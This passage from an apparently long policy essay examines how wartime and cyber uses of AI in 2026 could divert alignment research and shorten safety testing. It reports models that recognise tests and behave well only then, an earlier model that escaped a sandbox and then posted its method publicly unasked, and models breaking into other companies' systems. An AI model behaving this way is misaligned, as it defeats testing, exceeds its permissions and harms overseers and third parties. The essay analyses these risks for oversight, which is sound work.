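Agents would also be much easier than scientists to return to their earlier research. Kurchatov had to start again with a new laboratory and colleagues whom the war had scattered. A lab can store an agent's notes, code and trained models for a year and resume the experiment the day the chips are free. The lab would still know how to do the work, though some of the results would be out of date if it had switched to a new model by then.

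The 1940s are a poor guide to how much a pause in alignment research would matter. A theory of wings that arrived in 1946 was still useful, and the delay had not made aircraft more dangerous. Alignment research, however, loses much of its value if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. If capabilities research continued, a 21-month interruption like the Soviet one could use up all the time available for alignment research.

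A government could not expand AI research in a short crisis the way OSRD expanded science. New money in 1940 brought students and industrial engineers into laboratories within months, but the supply of chips for AI research barely changes in that time. In a war lasting years, governments could build more data centres, and the comparison with the 1940s would be closer. They might then pay for new work on secure computers or on monitoring agents, and some of it could help alignment research for decades, as radar research helped electronics. But OSRD's lasting benefits went to the fields it chose to fund, so alignment research would need government funding to benefit in the same way.

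Displaced research can also move to other organizations. Juergen Melzer, in the same NASA volume as Launius, describes how Japan's large aircraft makers concentrated on production during the war while small firms took on more of the research and development. One of them, Kayaba, built an autogyro, a forerunner of the helicopter, for hunting submarines. Universities and non-profit groups could similarly continue some alignment research using open models, but they would have few chips and no access to the labs' newest systems.

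### Research that left no record

Successful wartime programmes are far better documented than the work people abandoned for them. Economists can count the nearly 8,000 inventions, 3,000 patents and 2,500 scientific articles that OSRD's projects produced, but a physicist who dropped an experiment in 1940 and never returned to it may have left only a notebook. Kurchatov's interrupted research is famous because he went on to build a bomb. Historians are much less likely to notice a project that would have mattered but never restarted, so the known cases probably understate what was lost.

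Gross and Sampat warn that insiders' accounts of OSRD may not be fully objective, since some of those insiders were also campaigning over postwar science policy. German engineers and generals who had lost the war had the opposite incentive, to make their leaders' decisions look worse. They could blame Göring's or Hitler's orders for weapons that had arrived late for other reasons, which would overstate the harm done by diversion.

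The NACA itself added to the gap by publishing few of its failures. When a Senate committee pressed NACA chairman Jerome Hunsaker about this in 1946, he replied, "You wouldn't expect us to publish a discussion of a dead cat". Roland comments that many people in the industry would have wanted to know what caused the failures.

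## What military and cyber use of AI in 2026 diverted

In 2026 the United States used frontier AI in a war and, according to press reports, against foreign computer networks. These events test premises 2 and 3 more directly than the 1940s can. A government can take four things from a lab: running time on finished models, engineers, research agents, and research compute. Running time usually comes from the chips that serve customers, so alignment research loses little when a government takes it. The public evidence from 2026 shows the US government taking running time and about six engineers, but it does not show the government taking research agents or research compute.

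### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The admiral in charge called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

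Planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports. It proposes targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage afterwards. Claude was one of the models built into it.

Accounts differ on how much Claude did. The Washington Post described Maven and Claude as a combined system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that made Maven easier to use. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate chatbots, and on this account Claude coordinated them without recommending targets. A source familiar with the system told CBS News that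 Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. All three accounts may be true, since Maven could rank targets while the language model inside it only summarised reports. The Pentagon declined to give examples, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

Alongside Claude, Maven included another frontier model, xAI's Grok. In a June court filing, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in the first four days. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the filing opposed a pollution lawsuit against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

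#### How much computing the campaign used

At the campaign's peak, Maven's users processed about 20 billion tokens in a day. Breaking Defense reports that peak daily use had risen by 4,425%. This is very little by the AI industry's standards. Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, according to PC Gamer's *'AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever'*, or 20 billion about every 16 seconds. A war that needed a hundred times as many tokens as the Iran campaign would add less than 2% to Google's load. The comparison is rough because some models need much more computing per token than others, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

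Stanley nevertheless called compute "a bottleneck" in May and said the fear of running out kept him awake, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The bottleneck probably exists because secret data has to stay on approved machines, and the military has few of them. A lab's research clusters therefore have some protection from diversion in a short war.

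The military used agents in the campaign. Stanley said "agentic workflows" used 894 million tokens a day. But Breaking Defense describes tools that let people with little programming skill build agents for routine tasks, and those agents are very different from ones that plan and run research.

The campaign against Iran used running time on finished models that the military had already installed. The Pentagon was confident enough in its supply of AI that it declared Anthropic a security risk in the first week of the war. Iran is far weaker than the United States, so American leaders had little reason to fear losing. A war with China would give them much stronger reasons to ask the labs for new capabilities, so the campaign is weak evidence of what they would take from the labs in such a war.

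A crisis can permanently raise demand for AI. Military use of Maven kept spreading after the campaign. By September every US combatant command used it, and staff had found uses for it in logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

#### What the campaign suggests about premise 3

The xAI filing is the best hint of which work the government would protect. Stanley told the court that the military's ability to keep up with adversaries would suffer if xAI could not continue improving Grok. The Justice Department used this argument to defend the power supply of the data centres where xAI trains its models, in effect treating capabilities research as a military need.

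Officials who think this way in a larger crisis would try to spare capabilities research, so the chips would have to come from customers and alignment research. The main reason to doubt premise 3 is that capabilities research has far more compute to give up, and that reason would no longer apply. But the filing concerned one lab and one power plant, and it was a lawyer's argument in a lawsuit rather than a policy for dividing chips.

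The campaign may also have had too few people to check the targets. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that US intelligence had missed the change. According to the Defense One article on Claude, the military was choosing targets faster than people could verify them. Out-of-date intelligence caused such errors long before AI, so it is hard to say how much the speed of targeting contributed.

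Kane and Chaudhry find a similar shortage of testing staff. The Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier to eight on its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff. If it tried to hire evaluators quickly, it would be looking for many of the same skills as alignment teams.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA wanted a newer model than the ones in Maven. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA had access to Mythos by April, even though its parent department was trying to remove Anthropic's products.

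In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, according to a Small Wars Journal summary (*Financial Times*, 2026). They were teaching NSA staff to use Mythos and building custom applications (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). The newspaper's anonymous sources said the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in any, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

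The scope of the offensive work remains unconfirmed. In August, officials described the NSA's use as "experimental" in a New York Times report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

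This supports premise 2 for models. The NSA badly wanted a particular model and got it within weeks, despite a formal ban and without a war to justify the hurry. It also got engineers, though very few. Nobody has reported which teams they came from, but technology companies ordinarily train users and build applications for large customers.

The jobs of the engineers a government borrows may matter more than their number. Borrowing six engineers could stop hundreds of research agents if those engineers supervise them, but would stop none if they work in sales.

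#### Competition for Anthropic's compute

The most direct public sign of rivalry over compute also involves Mythos. When about 50 organisations had access to the model, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add some 70 companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials worried about security and also feared that more users would limit the government's own access, because they believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors.

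The government protected its own supply by stopping the lab from taking on more customers. This hurt the companies that were waiting for Mythos, but there is no sign that it hurt alignment research. It would not count as displacement under the displacement model, because the government took no chips that anyone was using. A government that can limit a lab's customers has less need for the research clusters, but the limit also deprives the lab of revenue that could have paid for more chips.

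#### The June order and Anthropic's foreign researchers

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not enforce this customer by customer, so it switched both models off for every customer that day. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

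Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 under the order. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency's red teams, which attack US networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, were among those that lost access. They had been using Mythos through a programme for outside defenders, so they were cut off along with its other users. The agency may have kept some earlier versions.

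By late June, the Commerce Department was letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to GovCon Wire. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

This is the clearest documented case in 2026 of a government taking research tools from a frontier lab's staff. It lasted up to 18 days, and nobody moved to military work. Any foreign alignment researchers at Anthropic would have lost access to the best models, and so to the best agents, but could still use older ones. The number of people affected is not public. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, repeats guesses that between 30% and 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign, and complains that the order slowed the most safety-focused lab. *Why the US Restricted Anthropic's Mythos and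 Fable* (McCann, 2026) reports that the order also took up the time of senior technical staff, who went to Washington to negotiate.

In June a government worried about security locked some researchers out. The five premises do not cover a case like this, because in them alignment research suffers when the government wants its resources for something else. In a great-power crisis the government would worry more about security, and a similar order could last for months.

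### The task force for classified networks

General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the part of the US military that fights in computer networks. In the spring or early summer of 2026, he set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on the government's most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which draws on a Politico report, says a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and most of its technical experts come from the NSA's AI Security Center.

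The known staff of the task force therefore come from the government. If the task force succeeds, more of the work in a later crisis could run on the NSA's machines instead of the labs' chips.

Cyber Command is also trying not to depend on any one company. Its chief AI officer, Reid Novotny, is building systems that let staff switch between models from any supplier, and he would even allow an open model made in China. Using an open model that was good enough for the mission would divert nothing from a frontier lab. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that 2026 was the first year the command had money set aside for AI.

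Another policy could bring cyber operations closer to the labs. In the summer, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which private companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Companies would presumably run such agents on commercial chips, the kind that alignment research uses. The government had not yet written the detailed rules, so there is no record yet of what the programme diverts.

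### Defensive work

Labs' best models can also protect computer networks, and Anthropic has offered its own for this without a government order. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their systems. The programme grew from 40 participants to about 150, including the European Union's main cybersecurity agency, according to CPO Magazine.

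The US government did not give its civilian cyber defenders priority. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in April the NSA already had access to Mythos but CISA, the agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, did not. The administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the agency got full access to the preview version around June 10 but still had no clear White House guidance on using it.

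Defenders had good reason to want Mythos, which found flaws in classified US systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had described it breaking into almost all such systems within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood, so the extent of the flaws is uncertain.

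#### Attacks with the help of AI agents

Attackers already use AI agents against governments. Just Security describes a month-long operation that began in December 2025, in which attackers used Claude to help steal bulk data from several Mexican government agencies. In the summer of 2026, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it called the first of its kind, and suspicion fell on groups linked to China. Just Security expects such attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as models improve and more of them become free to download.

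In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier models could sharply change the cyber threat within months, Defense One reports. The alliance expected the models to help both attackers and defenders move faster.

A government facing a wave of such attacks might ask the labs for their research agents. It may not need the best ones, because the attackers Anthropic has caught mostly used weaker models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, in an attempt to copy the model's abilities. The cases include only misuse of Claude that Anthropic noticed, so they are weak evidence about the most skilled attackers.

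#### Whether defence competes with alignment research

The best argument for using strong models for defence is that defenders have a limited head start. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the leading open models less than a year behind the frontier. By next year, ordinary criminals may therefore be able to find flaws that only Mythos can find today. Fixing those flaws early also gives some protection against rogue AI.

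Defensive cyber work may even have helped Anthropic's researchers regain access to their models. In June an administration official told Axios that the new models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). By that reasoning, the sooner defenders fixed the flaws, the sooner foreign staff could work with the best agents again. The official's comment does not show that this was why the restrictions ended.

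Still, securing a network does not make a model better aligned. If a lab moved its agents from alignment research to finding software flaws, it would be better protected against a badly behaved model but would learn less about how to train a good one. The move could also easily become permanent, even if it was meant only for an emergency, because defensive work continues as long as programmers write new software and attackers get better models.

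Glasswing seems to be a good trade-off for safety as long as it runs on computing capacity that would otherwise serve customers. The participants supply most of the people who check and fix the flaws, so the programme need not take many supervisors from the lab. The trade-off would be much worse if the lab had to use its alignment cluster to meet a sudden government request.

### What secrecy hides

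No public evidence shows a lab moving alignment researchers, alignment agents or their compute to military or cyber work in 2026. How strongly this suggests that no lab did so depends on how likely outsiders would be to find out.

The absence of reports that labs diverted staff is good evidence that no large diversion took place. Reporters learned about a group of just six engineers at one of the most secretive agencies in the country. More than 1,300 AI workers had publicly called for slower development by August, so many people at the labs are willing to speak up. A lab that moved its alignment team to cyber operations would have trouble keeping that secret. But one or two borrowed specialists could easily go unnoticed, particularly if their security clearances stopped them from telling colleagues about the work.

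Chips are easier to move in secret, because a lab can reassign them in software and only a few managers need to know. The best public figure for the share of compute used for safety is Anthropic's 6%, which covers one week in July. No matching figure exists from before the Iran campaign, so an outsider could not tell whether the share fell in March and recovered by summer.

The Maven figures are no guide to the NSA's computing use either. Agents that search foreign networks for days could use far more computing than officers who ask for summaries, and the agency does not publish how much it uses or whose machines it uses. Even Anthropic's alignment researchers might not know if another part of the company were supplying the agency.

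Outsiders know even less about China. If its military had borrowed a lab's researchers or chips in 2026, there would probably be no public record of it.

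## Shortened safety testing and the use of unfinished models

A lab could keep all its chips and alignment researchers through a crisis and still give the military a model that nobody had tested properly. Premise 4 is that models would enter service with less testing than in peacetime. Officials might shorten the tests of a finished model or ask for a research model that the lab has not finished. There is good public evidence that the United States has shortened its own military testing, but very little that it has used research models for military purposes.

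### Four kinds of compression

| Kind | Example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests | 3,000 trials instead of 30,000 | Rare failures |
| Less time | One week instead of three months | Faults that build up slowly, and tricks that attackers need time to find |
| Tests in parallel with other work | Testers examine the model while engineers install it | Little, if the results arrive before anyone relies on the model |
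| Tests postponed to the field | Soldiers use the model and report faults | Possibly nothing, but a fault does its damage before anyone finds it |

Running tests alongside other work mainly costs money, because a bad result wastes the work done in the meantime. AI adds the risk that engineers will keep training the model while testers examine an earlier version, so the results apply to a model that nobody will use.

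Unlike torpedo makers, labs can save time by testing many copies of a model at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack runs in AISI's Zero Energy test took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take 53 years one after another, but a thousand copies would finish them in under three weeks, for about $5 million. In a crisis, however, safety testing would compete with everything else for chips, and a shortage could shorten the tests even if nobody ordered that.

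### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate, p, that would still produce a clean record in n tests 5% of the time. Setting the probability of a clean record equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

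After 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the military then uses the model a million times, it should prepare for up to about 100 failures. After only 3,000 such trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Shorter testing leaves users knowing less about the model's real failure rate but does not change that rate, which may be far below either bound.

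Small tests are weak evidence of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attack runs, but a model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand test questions made from ten templates are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Copies of a model also share its faults, so an enemy who finds an input that defeats one copy can use it on all of them the same day, and the thousand failures might then happen together at the worst time.

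A model that recognises tests weakens the evidence further. Suppose it notices that it is in a test in a fraction r of the trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other trials reveal anything about its behaviour in service, so the bound rises to

3 ÷ ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 trials as tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000, the same as if the testers had run only 3,000. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Testers in a hurry are also likely to build less realistic tests, which would raise the share of trials the model recognises (r) while the number of trials (n) was being cut.

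In 2025, models could already tell to some extent when they were being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that the best model they tried could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, researchers suppressed internal signals that seemed to track whether the model thought it was in a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

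### Precedents from torpedoes, the atomic bomb and vaccines

The US Navy had hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo when it entered the Second World War. Each one cost about $10,000, and prewar budgets were small, so the navy was reluctant to blow any up. It had tested the torpedo's secret magnetic exploder against a real target only twice, in 1926, and one of the two shots failed. Its depth tests used practice warheads that were lighter than live ones.

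In combat the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. After the navy corrected this, crews found that the magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. When they switched it off, the ordinary firing pin tended to jam on a direct hit. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker, and 11 of them hit without exploding. The navy fixed the last of these faults that autumn, nearly two years into the war.

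Field use did reveal the faults, but slowly. Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975) describes how the navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews for missing. The bureau accepted the depth problem only after an admiral in Australia had torpedoes fired through a fishing net and measured the holes. The bureau could have run that test before the war at almost no cost.

The Los Alamos physicists faced a risk they could not test, because a single failure might have killed everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first bomb test. They found a margin of safety even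 on assumptions that favoured ignition, but still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Even the Manhattan Project, in a race with Germany, made time to examine a catastrophic risk. This was easier because the work needed only a few theorists and the physics was fairly well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a powerful AI model will behave. Calculations can also be wrong, as when Los Alamos tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954. It exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium.

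Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for covid-19 vaccines in 2020, saved time mainly by overlapping steps. The government paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The final trials were still large, with about 30,000 people in Moderna's and 44,000 in Pfizer's. That October, the Food and Drug Administration asked for about two months of follow-up before it would authorise a vaccine, despite objections from the White House.

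Some faults appeared only after the vaccines were in use. About 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine in its trial, so if none of them had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. Doctors noticed a rarer side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle in young men, after millions of people had been vaccinated. They found it because the country had a system for reporting side effects and people who read the reports.

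Of these three cases, Operation Warp Speed is the best example for a rushed AI programme to follow. A government could prepare secure computers, train operators and get staff security clearances while the model was being tested, then abandon that work if the model failed. The military would have to be willing to lose the money and give up the model, and in a crisis giving up the model would be harder.

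### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, Hegseth tells officials to have the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Meeting this deadline is a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't keep up may lose the contract. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

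Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in Pentagon writing often means agreement between offices, and the sentence comes in a passage about the speed of deployment, so it may not be a rejection of alignment research.

The 30 days begin when a lab releases a model, after the lab has finished its own tests. The strategy therefore shortens the Pentagon's tests of how a model performs in military use. It does not call for research models. But with a new model arriving every month or two, any test that takes longer will finish after the military has replaced the model.

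The Pentagon has found it hard to move this fast. Courtney (2026), a navy engineering officer, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that permission to run new software on military networks routinely takes three to six months. The Board deals with obstacles one at a time, and no joint standard sets how much test evidence is enough. If the Air Force certifies a model, the Navy need not even read the results. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's first projects. These delays protect testing only by accident, and some are pure waste. In a crisis, leaders could remove them in a week without putting anything better in their place.

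Congress has kept some requirements that the Board cannot waive. Courtney describes a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the department to set up a team to write performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. Laws on operational testing still apply to major weapons programmes, which do not include subscriptions to language models.

The office with the most experience of such testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts do not halve the number of trials, but they leave fewer people who can tell a service that its trials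 were too easy.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the 30-day rule defeats its own purpose, because troops learn not to trust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out where it fails. They also point out that Memorandum 11 makes assurance one of its four pillars but doesn't assign it to a particular office or direct any money to it.

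Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers can't say whether a system is safe enough until someone has set a limit on acceptable risk. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed such limits during the Cold War, with an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West think that talk of an AI arms race has let developers avoid fixed limits and choose their own. They are equally critical of AI safety organisations, whose "existential" risks they consider speculative, but one can disagree with them about that and still accept their point about limits. The failure-rate calculation shows how many trials a given limit requires. Without a limit, no one can show that a hurried official ran too few.

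### Waivers for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has stricter rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before operational use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also explains.

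The urgent-need waiver covers only the senior review. The duty to test is in a separate section that has no urgent-need exception. Under that section, the weapon must go through realistic trials, including a search for unexpected behaviour, and further tests when its software changes. A waiver would therefore remove the senior officials' check that the testing has happened, but the weapon's owners would still have to do it.

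For AI research agents, the limits on the directive's scope matter more than the waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a foreign network or one that sorted intelligence. Its definition of fielding also excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments", and the January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation". An official in a hurry might call the early use of a weapon an experiment, though that description would be hard to defend once the weapon was firing at a real enemy.

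Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon uses the review. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had gone through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. With that deadline, notice of a waiver issued during a three-week confrontation could arrive after the fighting had ended.

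CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes rival bills in Congress, of which the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. A revision that kept the senior review but loosened the testing section would do more harm than a wider waiver, because the reviewers would have less evidence.

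### Emergency clauses in labs' safety policies

Most frontier labs publish policies that make developing or releasing a model conditional on tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards against them. Several of these policies allow the lab to relax its rules in specified circumstances.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had an emergency clause under which Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary war scare would not be serious enough to qualify. But the requirement to consult the government would not be an obstacle if the government itself asked Anthropic to loosen the restrictions.

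Later versions make more allowance for competitors. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In the third version, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

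OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a looser condition. The company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

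A great-power crisis would strain these clauses. An American lab would probably hear from an intelligence agency that a Chinese lab had deployed a dangerous model, and it would have no way to check the claim. If a lab relaxed its safeguards to fill a secret order, it could hardly announce this publicly. Under the competitor clauses, each lab that lowers its safeguards also gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

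### Why a government would want a research model

Models improve so quickly that a few months' lead can decide whether a mission succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed no more than about three months later, always did. If a crisis had come in August, an unfinished version of Astra might have been far more useful to a military hacker than the finished Sol.

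Codebreakers have a similar reason to be interested in the labs' internal work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. In a war, the government might instead ask them to pursue it, which would take a great many chips.

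The closest known case to the government taking an unfinished model is the NSA's use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Axios reported in April. But Anthropic had tested that model at length and published the results, so this does not show that the government has taken an unfinished one. The NSA's deputy director has not disclosed whether any developer has given the agency an unreleased system, according to DiMolfetta.

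A research model may lack much of its alignment training, as the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's August study did. A government that took such a checkpoint would get most of the model's ability but little of its alignment training. The government might even prefer an early version, because it may also refuse fewer requests.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes a test in which researchers put an earlier version of the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and told it to try to escape and send a message to the person running the test. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. On a military mission, posting such details could reveal the operation to the enemy.

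A research model may also lack the lab's usual outer safeguards, such as monitors tuned to the ways that model fails. Outside testers will not have seen it, and operators will have no list of known faults. If the lab moves the model to a government computer in a hurry, a foreign spy may find it easier to steal.

Labs' own controls have failed even when the people running the models knew them better than a military unit would know a model it had received the day before. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Claude models reached three other companies after an error gave them internet access.

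### Pre-release access and the NSA

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered on June 2 could give the government early access to such models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a secret test of their hacking ability. Developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also calls for limits on how the government uses the models, so access for testing does not allow it to use them in operations.

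An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days for testing. Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because labs could now take part without delaying their releases. The government had cut its own testing time by two-thirds to stay competitive, even though there was no crisis.

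The order covers how well a model can hack, but not whether it would pursue aims of its own or conceal its mistakes. A high score on the secret test shows that a model is dangerous and also shows the NSA's operators that it would be useful to them.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does broader testing. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Labs also give it versions with fewer safeguards, and its newest agreements allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

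The rest of the system is mostly secret too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Hiding a test of hacking ability makes sense, since publishing it would help attackers and let labs train for it, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing if officials quietly make the test easier during a crisis. DiMolfetta reports that the programme does not cover open models.

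There is also evidence that a government worried about its enemies does not always want models released sooner, which counts against premise 4. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Forlini reports that after the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned.

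This is a serious objection to the idea that crises only speed things up. In all these cases, though, the government was limiting what other people could do with a model. It could block a public release and use the same model itself, with the NSA as both tester and customer. The model would then enter service without scrutiny from outside researchers and millions of ordinary users.

### The case for speed

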